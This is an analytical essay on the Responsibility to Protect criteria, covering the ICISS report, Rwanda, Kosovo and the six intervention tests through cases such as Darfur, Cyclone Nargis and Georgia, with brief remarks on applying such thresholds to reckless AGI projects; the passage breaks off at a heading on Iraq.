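# The Responsibility to Protect criteria as pre-agreed thresholds for coercive action, and their possible use against reckless AGI projects

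## Why states looked for agreed rules on intervention

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) is the principle that a state must protect its own population from atrocities, and that other states take on that responsibility when it fails. The name comes from *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS, or the Commission), an independent panel that the Canadian government had convened. The report also proposed six tests that states should satisfy before they send armed force into another country to stop mass killing there. All UN members endorsed the principle at a summit in 2005, but the text they adopted left out most of the tests.

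The Responsibility to Protect criteria attempt to set out, before any particular crisis, when some states may coerce another. They are therefore a possible model for dealing with other kinds of danger, such as a reckless project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. But they were developed to address an older problem about war and sovereignty.

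### What the UN Charter permits

Modern law on the use of force starts from the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. On a first reading, these articles rule out outside military action over a government's treatment of its own people.

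The Charter has two main exceptions to the ban. One is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state may use force if an armed attack occurs, and other states may help it, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. The other is authorization by the Council under Chapter VII. The Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then impose measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications, or turn to military action if it considers that such measures would be or have proved inadequate. Article 2(7) does not bar this enforcement. Regional organizations also need the Council's authorization for enforcement action.

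The UN Security Council has ten members serving two-year terms and five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore veto a resolution by voting against it, though by long practice an abstention does not block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself or an ally.

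The UN Charter's rules on force don't clearly cover a government that massacres its own citizens. Such a government has attacked no other state, so Article 51 gives other states no right to use force against it. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister and one of the Commission's two chairs, wrote in *The Responsibility to Protect* (2004) that the Charter is "quite silent" on force to protect another state's nationals. The Security Council can still act by treating an internal catastrophe as a threat to international peace, as it did over Somalia in the early 1990s, but it worked case by case. Chesterman's *"Responsibility to Protect" Discussed at New York Seminar*, an account of a meeting of diplomats and officials in February 2002, noted that the resolutions on Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti had each described the situation as exceptional, unique or extraordinary. Some at the meeting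 thought this was a minor drawback if it secured action, but it also meant that nobody could use those resolutions to predict how the Council would respond to the next crisis.

### Rwanda and Kosovo

The independent inquiry set up by the United Nations reported in 1999 that Hutu extremists had planned and incited a genocide in Rwanda that killed about 800,000 people, mainly from the Tutsi minority, in roughly 100 days between April and July 1994. UN peacekeepers were already in the country. On 11 January their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had cabled New York about an informant in a militia who had been ordered to register every Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was extermination. The informant also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. In April Belgian soldiers were killed and Belgium withdrew. On 21 April, with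 the massacres under way, the Security Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. No permanent member had used a veto to block help. The Council reversed course on 17 May and approved a force of 5,500, but by late July only 550 troops were in place. The inquiry blamed scarce resources and a persistent lack of political will. Its chairman, the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, told the Council in April 2000 that 2,500 troops should have been able to prevent at least part of the genocide, according to a United Nations (2000) press release, though that judgement cannot be tested.

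Five years later, states did intervene in Kosovo, a province of Yugoslavia with an ethnic Albanian majority, where Belgrade's forces were fighting separatists and driving civilians from their homes. On 24 March 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, began bombing Yugoslavia without authorization from the Council, where Russia and China opposed the campaign and could have vetoed any approval. That day the UN Secretary-General, Annan (1999), in *Secretary-General deeply regrets Yugoslav rejection of political settlement*, regretted Belgrade's refusal of a peace deal and said the Council should be involved in any decision to use force. Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution demanding an immediate halt. The Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3, with only China and Namibia joining Russia in favour, as the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation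 of Use of Force* (1999) recorded. The margin is evidence that most members did not want to condemn the bombing, but the vote did not make the bombing lawful, because Chapter VII requires an affirmative decision to authorize force. The Commission thought the NATO governments had asserted a legal justification but barely argued it. Their moral case looked much stronger, although critics alleged that the intervention had caused more carnage than it averted.

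The failures in Rwanda and Kosovo were different, and better rules would have had to address each differently. The Security Council had the legal authority to act in Rwanda but lacked the will. A group of states intervened over Kosovo without the Council's authorization. Criteria that covered both cases would have to push reluctant governments to act and also restrain eager ones.

### Annan's challenge

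Kofi Annan discussed Rwanda and Kosovo together in his address on 20 September 1999 to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. He asked those who feared force without a Security Council mandate to suppose that a coalition had been ready to defend the Tutsi in Rwanda but had not received prompt authorization. Should it have stood aside? He asked those who saw Kosovo as the start of a new era whether such operations might set dangerous precedents "without a clear criterion to decide who might invoke these precedents". He declined to propose criteria himself.

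Governments remained divided. President Clinton told the same session that a group of nations could act without a UN mandate, as The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Just Intervention?* reported that week. Cuba's delegate thought it would be "suicidal" to endorse the right of intervention that NATO had exercised in Kosovo, and described the prospect as intervention by a handful of powers with an economic and military monopoly, according to the United Nations (1999) summary of the October debate. Evans later described the Assembly's exchanges as cantankerous, with each side becoming more entrenched.

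Annan tried again in his Millennium Report of 2000. If humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, he asked, how should the world respond to a Rwanda, or to a Srebrenica? (In Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a "safe area", Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of people in 1995.)

### The Commission

Canada took up the question. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had presided over the Council meeting at which Carlsson presented the Rwanda findings, and he launched the Commission on 14 September 2000. According to the Commission's *Background* papers, he had in mind the precedent of the Brundtland Commission, which in the 1980s had proposed "sustainable development" as a way to reconcile economic development with environmental protection. Canada hoped to reconcile intervention with sovereignty in a similar way.

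Evans co-chaired the Commission with Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat and UN adviser. The ten other members included Fidel Ramos, a former president of the Philippines; Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa; Vladimir Lukin, deputy speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house; Cornelio Sommaruga, a former head of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Klaus Naumann, the German general who had chaired NATO's military committee during the Kosovo crisis. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Russia and the United States had a national on the panel. The Commission first met in Ottawa in November 2000 and over the next year consulted more than 200 people in twelve cities, including St Petersburg and the capitals of the other four permanent members. Canada and several foundations, most of them American, paid for the work,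 with help from Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Evans said the report was meant to satisfy lawyers and philosophers, to be acceptable in principle to governments in both rich and poor countries, and to be capable of moving those governments to act in a crisis. The second aim shaped the text a good deal. All twelve members agreed to the report, but the co-chairs admitted in their foreword that it did not fully match any member's preferred views. Some members had wanted more kinds of harm to justify force, and others fewer. They also disagreed about how much room to leave for action outside the Security Council. The report reflected their shared estimate of what was "politically achievable", so the tests are partly a negotiated compromise.

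The commission had largely finished its report before the attacks of 11 September 2001. It met once more, in Brussels at the end of that month, and made some adjustments. The foreword clearly distinguishes protecting people in another state from responding to an attack on one's own, for which Article 51 of the UN Charter gives much more explicit authority. Yet the co-chairs thought that four of the six tests (right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects) also applied to military action against terrorists. The idea that some of the tests might be useful beyond atrocities therefore dates from the original report.

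### From a right to a responsibility

The Commission is best known for changing the vocabulary of the debate. For a decade people had argued over a "right to intervene", or "humanitarian intervention". The Commission objected to this language for three reasons. It directed attention to the claims of the intervening states and away from the people in danger. It covered only the military operation, not prevention or rebuilding. And it made anyone who objected to an intervention seem anti-humanitarian. Aid organizations also did not want the word "humanitarian" attached to bombing.

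Under the "responsibility to protect", sovereignty includes a duty to keep the population safe, and this duty rests first with the state's own government. Other states have a fallback responsibility that takes effect when the government is unable or unwilling to act or is itself the perpetrator, so in theory a government that protects its people has nothing to fear from the doctrine. This fallback responsibility covers prevention, reaction and rebuilding, and allows military force only as an extreme form of reaction.

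According to Chesterman, Annan was delighted with the new wording and told the New York seminar, "I wish I had thought of this myself." The Commission was more cautious, conceding that new wording might make agreement easier but would still leave open who may intervene, when, and with what chance of success. The tests were meant to address those questions.

### The six tests

The Commission noted that there were almost as many lists of criteria in circulation as there were contributions to the debate, and judged that most of them overlapped. It reduced them to six headings:

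- Just cause: large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing is occurring or imminent.
- Right intention: the intervening states act primarily to halt or avert human suffering.
- Last resort: they have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe that lesser measures would not succeed.
- Proportional means: they plan the minimum force necessary to protect the people at risk.
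- Reasonable prospects: they have a reasonable chance of success, and acting is not likely to do more harm than holding back.
- Right authority: the proper body, which for the Commission meant the Security Council before any other, authorizes the operation.

Just cause is the threshold, so force cannot be considered without harm of that kind and scale. The Commission classed right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects as precautionary criteria, because an invasion can be a mistake even when its cause is just.

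The list comes from just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when going to war can be right. Augustine set out early conditions in the fifth century. In the thirteenth, Thomas Aquinas required the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a right intention, and later writers added the more prudential conditions. The Commission knew this history, but Evans explained that a panel claiming to speak for universal values thought it wiser not to emphasize a Christian and Eurocentric connection. Aquinas wrote about a ruler's decision to go to war, whereas the Commission needed conditions that nearly 190 governments could apply together to a war in another country.

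The Commission had some grounds for optimism. It reported that even in the states most strongly opposed to infringements of sovereignty, the people it consulted generally accepted that some emergencies must be exceptions. But these people were invited guests at roundtables, and governments could be less accommodating on the record, as Cuba's speech to the Assembly showed. Security Council members were even less receptive. They had been discussing guidelines for intervention for two years with little progress, and one Council representative told the New York seminar, "We've gone through much of this and rejected it."

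States have reason to agree on rules early because governments judge a rule differently once they know whom it will affect. Once a crisis has begun, the accused state has allies, its neighbours have interests, and governments treat any proposed standard as a judgment on that case. Before a crisis, a government has to allow that the same rule might one day protect it or be used against it. But this uncertainty is never complete. In 2001 nobody could predict where the next Rwanda would happen, though weak states could guess that they were more likely targets than strong ones, and each permanent member of the Security Council knew it had a veto. The six tests raise the question whether states can still agree in advance when coercion is permissible, and whether they will keep to that agreement in a real case. The question applies first to mass atrocities and possibly later to dangerous technology.

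## Just cause: what harm is grave enough, and how it is proved

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty expected governments to agree more easily in a crisis if they had already settled which kinds of emergency could justify force. It set out to define those emergencies "with as much precision as possible". It started from a presumption against intervention, which it compared to the medical rule of first doing no harm. Foreign force can make a civil conflict worse, and rebels who expect outside help may start a campaign of violence to attract it. The just cause threshold describes harm grave enough to override that presumption.

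### The two triggers

The harm has to be serious and irreparable, and either under way or imminent. The Commission accepted two kinds:

- Large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended, with genocidal intent or not", that results from deliberate state action, from a state's neglect or inability to act, or from the collapse of the state.
- Large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended", whether the perpetrators use killing, forced expulsion, acts of terror or rape.

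Either trigger is enough. The loss-of-life trigger depends on the scale of the deaths, whatever the motive. The words "with genocidal intent or not" removed a legal obstacle, because under the 1948 Genocide Convention killing counts as genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and outsiders rarely have direct evidence of that intent. Ethnic cleansing does involve a motive, to remove a group from an area, but mass expulsion can meet that trigger even if few people die.

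The Commission also thought it made no basic moral difference whether a government or some other armed group was endangering people. The harm did not have to cross a border either, because the Commission expected the Security Council to keep treating extreme internal crises as threats to international peace, as it had in the 1990s.

Some situations on the Commission's list can arise without deliberate killing. One is state collapse that exposes people to mass starvation. Another is an overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophe in which significant loss of life is occurring or threatened and the government is unwilling or unable to cope or call for help. A government could therefore meet the threshold by letting many people die after an earthquake.

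The exclusions narrow the threshold considerably. The Commission ruled out force against systematic racial discrimination, or the imprisonment and repression of political opponents, unless these escalated to killing or ethnic cleansing, though sanctions might be appropriate. By this standard, apartheid in South Africa would not in itself have justified an invasion. The Commission treated military coups the same way, but noted that the Security Council might authorize force on ordinary peace and security grounds, or an ousted government might ask for military help. It also left out the rescue of a state's own nationals abroad and the response to terrorist attacks, because existing law on self-defence already covered them.

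Some critics still thought the bar was too low. In *When Duty Calls* (2012), the political scientist Robert Pape proposed a stricter test and argued that R2P would allow intervention in "virtually every instance of anarchy and tyranny". Evans and Thakur, the Commission's two principal authors, replied in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect (R2P)* (2013) that the 2005 World Summit had since limited the doctrine to four atrocity crimes, but they conceded that the original benchmark of a "population suffering serious harm" had been too broad. This conceded more than they needed to, because the Commission had used that phrase in its general statement of principle, which also covers diplomacy and sanctions, and had set a narrower threshold for military force from the start.

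### Acting before the killing starts

"Apprehended" here means expected or feared. The Commission accepted anticipatory military action if there was clear evidence that large-scale killing was likely. It considered it morally untenable to make states wait for a genocide to begin before they could act to stop it. Rwanda, where the UN commander sent a warning three months before the genocide, was the obvious example. Evans and Thakur later argued that force would be justified only if a genocide was about to break out, as in Rwanda, and not if there was just a suspicion that one might break out "at some undefined point in the future". But the Commission did not define how likely the killing had to be, or how soon it had to be expected.

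Pape's test would rule out anticipatory action. According to The Global Observatory's *Debating the Use of Force* (2013), a crisis meets the test only when a government is already sponsoring mass killing, thousands of people are dead and thousands more are in danger. The Atlantic Council noted that Pape had criticized the genocide standard as a catch-22, because by the time a genocide is clear, it is often too late to stop it. His own test has a milder form of the same problem, because it requires thousands of deaths first. It also excludes mass killing by a government's enemies.

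The fate of El Fasher, a city in the Darfur region of Sudan, shows why both points matter. *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), given to a committee of the British parliament, describes how the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University used satellite images of burned villages to track the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia at war with Sudan's army. By July 2023 the lab had concluded that the RSF would probably launch a full-scale attack on as many as 1.5 million people in and around the city. That month Raymond, who directs the lab, urged members of the Security Council to move a UN brigade from South Sudan before the dry season made the roads passable, but admitted that they were unlikely to do so. The lab issued nearly 70 reports during the siege that followed. No protection force arrived, and when the RSF took the city in October 2025, its fighters began a mass killing of civilians.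 UN investigators concluded in July 2026 that these atrocities bore the markers of genocide, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026).

Raymond had been pressing for action, so his testimony is one side's account of how officials handled the warnings. But the forecast was right about the place and the victims, though less exact about the timing. The lab judged an assault imminent in November 2023, almost two years before the city fell, and a government that insisted on strict imminence could have dismissed the warning for months. By the time nobody could dismiss it, an earthen wall surrounded the city and people could not get out.

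### Why the Commission gave no number

The Commission did not try to quantify "large scale". It accepted that opinions might differ in marginal cases, such as when many small attacks add up to a large atrocity, but it did not expect major disagreement over most cases.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum number of deaths. If the threshold were 10,000, a regime could stop at 9,000, spread the killing over several years or hide the bodies. Its opponents would have an incentive to exaggerate, and foreign governments that did not want to get involved could wait for a better count. A minimum would also be useless in anticipatory cases, where the aim is to act before people are killed.

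The figures are also unreliable. GAO's *Darfur Crisis* (2006), by the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed six estimates of deaths in Darfur after war broke out there in 2003. Published totals ran as high as about 400,000, but they covered different populations and periods, and there was little consensus. According to African Arguments' *Deaths in Darfur*, the experts thought the most reliable study was one of the lower ones, by the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters. Even those researchers had made unusually pessimistic assumptions at every stage, because advocates had politicized the subject by claiming extremely high death rates. Estimates for El Fasher differ even more. The UN human rights office counted at least 6,000 deaths in the first six days, while Raymond's lab assessed that the RSF might have killed as many as 60,000 people over two months. The RSF burned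 and buried corpses for months, so a full count is probably impossible.

However, governments can exploit a vague standard. Nobody can disprove a government's claim that moderate violence is large-scale if it wants to intervene, or that a massacre is a series of local incidents if it does not. Bad data is also a much stronger objection to an exact number than to a rough one. Even the lowest estimate for El Fasher is in the thousands, so a floor of "thousands" would have been usable there. The Commission could have adopted a rough floor for killing already under way and left anticipated killing to judgement. Regulators face a similar choice with AI thresholds, because they can measure the computation used to train a model more easily than its danger.

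### Who establishes the facts

People who agree on the threshold can still disagree about whether a particular crisis meets it. The Commission warned that the parties would produce competing versions of events, often to mislead opinion abroad. Ideally, a universally respected and impartial non-government body would report on how grave the situation was and whether the state could manage it. Many people suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross, but it was "absolutely unwilling" to take on the role. Its staff can work on every side of a war only because they stay out of political decisions. If a Red Cross report could lead to an invasion, any government committing atrocities would have a strong reason to expel them.

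The Commission did not find another candidate. It thought it "difficult to conceive of any institutional solution" that would put just cause beyond argument in every case. Instead it proposed several partial substitutes:

- Reports that UN agencies, such as the High Commissioners for Human Rights and for Refugees, produce in their normal work.
- Assessments by other credible international and non-governmental organizations and sometimes by the media.
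- A special fact-finding mission from the Security Council or the Secretary-General, if there is time.
- Advice to the Secretary-General from well-placed, objective witnesses. Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring any threat to peace to the Council's attention, a power that the Commission considered much underused.

All of these produce evidence, but no finding that governments have to accept. Within a few years there were three prominent disputes over whether a crisis was grave enough for outside action. Governments argued mainly about what the perpetrators intended, what kind of harm counted and whether the alleged crime had happened at all. How many deaths count as "large scale" was not the main issue in any of the disputes, which gives some support to the Commission's decision not to set a number.

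### Darfur: the same facts, two findings

When rebels in Darfur took up arms against the Sudanese government in 2003, the government backed Arab militias, known as the Janjaweed, which attacked the villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. In *The Crisis in Darfur*, his testimony to a Senate committee on 9 September 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell (2004) said that the government and the militias had committed genocide. State Department investigators had interviewed 1,136 refugees in Chad, and three-quarters reported that government troops had taken part in the attacks. Powell inferred an intent to destroy the targeted peoples from the perpetrators' conduct: they had killed and raped people, destroyed their food and obstructed aid, and the government had not stopped the violence despite repeated warnings.

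It was remarkable for one government to accuse another of genocide, but Powell added that "no new action is dictated by this determination". The Washington Times (2004) reported that there was no prospect of US troops going to Darfur. According to the Sudan Tribune, the African Union and the Arab League denied that there was a genocide, and the European Union said it lacked the information to decide. FindLaw observed that no other country had adopted the American conclusion.

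Powell also asked for a UN investigation. On 18 September the Security Council voted 11 to 0, with four abstentions, to request one. This was the kind of fact-finding mission the Commission had recommended. The five-member International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (2005) visited the region twice and reported on 25 January 2005. It found that government forces and militias had killed civilians, destroyed villages and driven people out on a widespread and systematic basis. It also accepted that the victims could count as a protected group, because both sides had come to see them as one. But it concluded that the government had not pursued a policy of genocide, because intent to destroy the group appeared to be missing.

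The inquiry based much of its reasoning on the fact that the attackers had spared many people. In January 2004, militias and officials executed more than 200 people at Wadi Saleh, a group of 25 Fur villages. Most of the dead were young men whom they accused of being rebels, and about 800 other people survived. The government generally let aid organizations supply the camps for displaced people, and the attackers left some ethnically mixed villages alone. The inquiry concluded that the planners mainly wanted to drive people from their homes as part of a campaign against the rebels. It left open whether particular individuals had genocidal intent, which it said was for a court to decide. It also warned that the crimes might be "no less serious and heinous than genocide".

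That warning was easy to overlook once the headline was "no genocide". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Says Darfur Violence Is Not Genocide* reported that Sudan's own inquiry, which finished at about the same time, also admitted massive abuses and denied genocide. The disagreement over genocide between Powell and the UN inquiry would not have mattered under the Commission's just cause threshold, because Darfur met it on either account. Both described killing on a very large scale. The fighting had displaced 1.65 million people within Darfur and sent more than 200,000 into Chad, and the UN inquiry found that the government had intended to drive particular tribes out on persecutory grounds.

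The inquiry's main practical result was that the Security Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court on 31 March 2005, as the inquiry had recommended. The court did not convict anyone for these crimes until October 2025, when it found the militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman guilty on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The American Society of International Law reports that he was sentenced to 20 years.

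### Cyclone Nargis: does obstructing aid count?

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 3 May 2008, killing about 140,000 people and severely affecting at least 1.5 million more. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk, 2015) recounts that the military government took three days to ask for foreign help and then obstructed it. Officials refused visas to international aid workers, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar. On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Security Council invoke R2P and impose the delivery of aid on the government. France's ambassador to the UN spoke of sending men, but President Sarkozy did not publicly support the idea.

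Kouchner had a good case for just cause under the Commission's original wording, because an overwhelming natural catastrophe had put many lives at risk and the government was unwilling to cope with it. But the 2005 Summit text covered only the four atrocity crimes. Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* explained that Kouchner therefore had to argue that withholding aid deliberately caused death and suffering on a scale that could amount to a crime against humanity. China answered that this was a natural disaster and not a matter for the Council. Other opponents feared that coercion would make the generals less cooperative, or that extending the doctrine to disasters would weaken support for using it against massacres.

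The Chinese reply missed the point, because Kouchner was objecting to the government's conduct after the storm. But the French argument was hard to prove, because someone would have had to separate, within days and without access to the area, the deaths caused by the obstruction from those caused by the cyclone. E-International Relations' *Burma and the responsibility to protect* cautioned that partisans can easily inflate or reduce casualty figures in such situations, and that the consequences already looked less grim than first feared.

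The Council did not impose aid. The appeal to R2P seems to have strengthened opposition to Council action, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4*, and Britain and the United States were also sensitive to the need for Myanmar's consent. France settled for asking the UN's relief coordinator to brief the Council. According to Global Policy Forum, the generals were reportedly accepting limited aid on their own conditions within days, and Kouchner later withdrew his call. Evans and Thakur, who had put natural catastrophes on the list in 2001, came to regard Myanmar as a "wrong-headed" use of the doctrine. Junk described the outcome as a return to R2P's original core of four crimes, but that core dates from 2005. The dispute confirmed that governments had dropped natural catastrophes from the Commission's threshold.

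### Georgia: a false claim of genocide

On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russian troops pushed them back and advanced deep into Georgia before a ceasefire on 12 August. Russia and South Ossetia accused Georgia of genocide, and Russia presented its campaign as a way to stop it.

The European Union's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009), led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, examined the war and the accusations. It put total deaths on all sides at about 850. The South Ossetians put their own dead at 365, a figure that probably included fighters as well as civilians. The mission concluded that the genocide allegations were "neither founded in law nor substantiated by factual evidence", as quoted in Civil.ge's *EU-Funded Report on August War*. It did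 find ethnic cleansing, but of ethnic Georgians. According to Crimes of War (2009), it also held that Russia could not rely on humanitarian intervention as a legal justification, partly because Russia had consistently rejected that justification over Kosovo.

The word "apprehended" is especially easy to abuse in a case like this, because an intervening state can always claim that its troops arrived in time to keep the death toll low. The best protection is the Commission's demand for clear evidence beforehand. Russia's charge failed even when investigators examined it afterwards.

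But the investigators reported in September 2009, thirteen months after the ceasefire. They had started work only at the end of 2008 and relied heavily on earlier inquiries by international organizations and human rights groups. They had no access to intelligence reports or to satellite imagery from intelligence sources, and they warned that their evidence was not adequate for judicial proceedings. Other governments had to judge Russia's claim in August 2008 without even this much evidence. A careful inquiry can discredit a false pretext and perhaps make the next one less likely to be believed, but the Georgia inquiry came far too late to affect the decision to send troops.

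## Last resort, proportionality, intention and prospects

Even when a crisis meets the just cause threshold, an intervention must still pass the four precautionary tests. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty wanted states to satisfy all four "at the outset", before they sent troops, and said it did not want to "license aggression with fine words". The tests concern plans, motives and predictions, which are harder for investigators to check than the events that mostly determine just cause, and easier for a government to misjudge or misrepresent.

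### Last resort

The Commission described non-military measures that states should explore first, including arms embargoes, freezing leaders' foreign assets, restricting trade in oil or diamonds, travel bans and suspension from international bodies. If a government is fighting an insurgent minority, outsiders should press both sides to negotiate. They can consider force only if good-faith attempts at compromise fail and full-scale violence has started or is expected.

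States can meet the last-resort test without trying every other measure first, because there is often no time. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the untried measures would have failed. This makes the test usable in an emergency, but it means governments have to judge whether sanctions they never imposed would have worked. They can only infer this from indirect evidence, such as whether the regime kept earlier agreements, how it reacted to past sanctions and who supplies it with money and weapons.

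The speed of the killing is usually the best evidence of whether force is a last resort. In Rwanda, about 8,000 people were murdered a day on average, so an asset freeze that took months to work would have been useless. When a regime kills more slowly, there is nearly always another measure short of force to try. Governments that want to fight can call that measure futile while others ask for another six months, and it is hard to prove either side wrong.

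The Commission also didn't say how quickly a measure has to work. Sanctions might force a regime to give in after two years, by which time most of the victims would be dead. The sensible reading is that a measure counts as an alternative to force only if it would work in time to save them. Negotiations can make the delay more harmful. *Force and the international community* (Freedman, 2017) notes that an opponent can use talks to consolidate its gains and replenish its forces, and suggests that earlier action in Syria after 2011 might have prevented later calamities.

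Some philosophers would drop the last-resort test. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, argued that obeying it can require states to cause or allow severe harm. Aloyo was criticizing a stricter version, in which states must attempt peaceful options for a reasonable time, so the objection has less force against the Commission's version, though it still has some. The Commission generally preferred sanctions to force, but it conceded that blanket sanctions can hurt civilians far more than they influence leaders. A short rescue operation could in principle do less harm than years of sanctions. *A threshold account of last resort in the ethics of war* (2024) defends the condition as essential to deciding when war is exceptionally justified. Last resort seems most defensible as a strong presumption that a government must rebut with evidence about the particular crisis.

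One much stricter sentence in the Commission's report allows military coercion only when "the responsibility to prevent has been fully discharged". Taken literally, this would stop states from rescuing people whose plight they had neglected. The Commission can't have intended that, because it most wanted to avoid another Rwanda, where outsiders had failed to act on the warnings.

### Proportional means

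The scale, duration and intensity of the operation should be the minimum necessary to achieve the humanitarian objective. The Commission also wanted the means to be proportionate to the original provocation, and the effect on the target's political system to be limited to what the purpose required. It expected intervening forces to obey all the laws of war, and thought there was a case for holding them to even higher standards because an intervention has a narrower aim than all-out war.

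A government could show that it meets the proportionality test by producing a plan that states the objective, the forces, the types of target and the conditions for withdrawal. Others could then ask whether a smaller operation would achieve the same objective.

Despite its name, the proportional means test is mainly a test of necessity. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that just war theory uses "proportionality" for a different condition, which makes a war wrong if its destruction is excessive compared with its benefits, even if it achieves them. If the smallest force able to stop a massacre of 1,000 people would kill 5,000, it would be the minimum necessary but clearly disproportionate. The Commission deals with that problem mostly through the reasonable prospects test.

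Soldiers tend to distrust the idea of minimum force. Freedman recounts that in 1984, after a suicide bomber killed 241 American marines in Beirut, US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger drew up his own tests for committing combat troops. Weinberger thought the United States should commit troops wholeheartedly and with the clear intention of winning, or not at all. The Commission instead told commanders to accept "incrementalism and gradualism", because their objective was to protect a population, not to defeat a state.

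The war in Bosnia gives Weinberger's view some support. Freedman concluded that a half-hearted engagement there could leave troops watching massacres helplessly, as at Srebrenica. A force too small to protect anyone also fails the Commission's test, since it doesn't achieve the objective. But a government that wants a cheap operation can always describe a small force as proportionate, and planners can't be sure how much force is really needed until they see how the enemy responds.

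### Right intention

The Commission accepted that states intervening mainly to stop suffering would usually have other motives too. It thought self-interest could even be useful, because a government that asks its public to accept casualties may need to show that the country gains something, such as fewer refugees or one less haven for terrorists. But it ruled out operations that aim from the start to change borders or to advance one armed group's claim to self-determination. It recognized that intervening states might have to occupy territory, but said they should commit from the outset to returning it or, if that is impossible, to placing it under temporary UN administration.

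Because governments can lie about their motives, the Commission looked at whether several states were acting together and whether the people at risk and other countries in the region supported the operation. These signs of intention are useful but far from conclusive. Allies can share an ulterior motive, neighbours have their own rivalries, and people under attack are hard to survey.

Regime change is the most difficult part of the test. Overthrowing a government is not, "as such", a legitimate objective, but the Commission accepted that disabling a regime's capacity to harm its own people may be essential. This distinction works well enough when the killers depend on something the government doesn't need to stay in power, such as a few artillery positions around a town, but it works badly when the army and police who are killing civilians also keep the government in office. Destroying enough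 of their capacity to stop the massacre may let the rebels win, but if it is left intact, the killing may resume once the foreign troops go home.

The political scientist Roland Paris called this the end-state problem in *Is It Possible to Meet 'The Responsibility to Protect'?* (Washington Post, 2014). Ending a mission safely requires much more than stopping the first massacre, so the mandate tends to expand. The best-known example is NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, which began with the defence of Benghazi and ended with the fall of the government. Intervening states can therefore end up overthrowing a regime even if they had no such aim at the start, and a test they apply only at the outset won't prevent this.

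### Reasonable prospects and the major powers

To judge whether force would work, and whether it would do more harm than holding back, a government has to forecast what will happen if it intervenes and what will happen if it doesn't. It needs to assess the opposing forces, the probable reaction of neighbouring states and its own ability to keep order afterwards. The Commission accepted that, as a result, some people "simply cannot be rescued except at unacceptable cost".

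The Commission's main worry was that a limited rescue might set off a larger war. Even a small risk of this can make an operation unjustified. Suppose an operation has a 70 per cent chance of saving 50,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a million. On average it would save 35,000 lives and cause 100,000 deaths, so it would fail the test even though the rescue would probably succeed. The Commission gave no such formula, and governments don't know the probabilities nearly this precisely.

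They may not learn much afterwards either. As Paris pointed out, the damage from a successful intervention is visible, while the atrocity it prevented never occurs. Critics can therefore underrate a successful rescue, and its defenders can exaggerate the massacre they say they prevented.

In paragraph 4.42 of its report, the Commission concluded that the reasonable prospects test would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if an intervention met every other condition. It was difficult to imagine such an operation succeeding or avoiding a major conflict. The Commission said the same of other major powers without permanent seats. This is a practical judgement and gives these states no legal immunity. Other countries could still use sanctions and other pressure against them, as they had against Indonesia over East Timor. But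 a government strong enough to make intervention disastrous is in effect exempt from force, which would also be an obstacle to using the criteria against an AI project in a major power.

The obvious objection is that this is a double standard. The Commission replied that even if interventions cannot be mounted in every justified case, that "is no reason for them not to be mounted in any case". A year later its co-chairs called this the only possible answer. Kenneth Roth, then executive director of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, argued similarly in a 2004 essay on Iraq. At least three million people had died in the war in eastern Congo, where intervention came late and was comparatively modest, but Roth thought it would be callous to abandon one group of victims because others had been neglected. He thought the right response was to help both.

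This is a good answer from the victims' point of view, because the suffering of people in a strong state is no reason to let people die in a weak one if outsiders can save them. It is less convincing to a government deciding whether to endorse the criteria. Such a government can see in advance that the rule will never lead to an invasion of China, Russia or the United States, but may lead to an invasion of its own territory. It might also conclude that the best protection is to become too dangerous to attack.

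### Iraq in 2003

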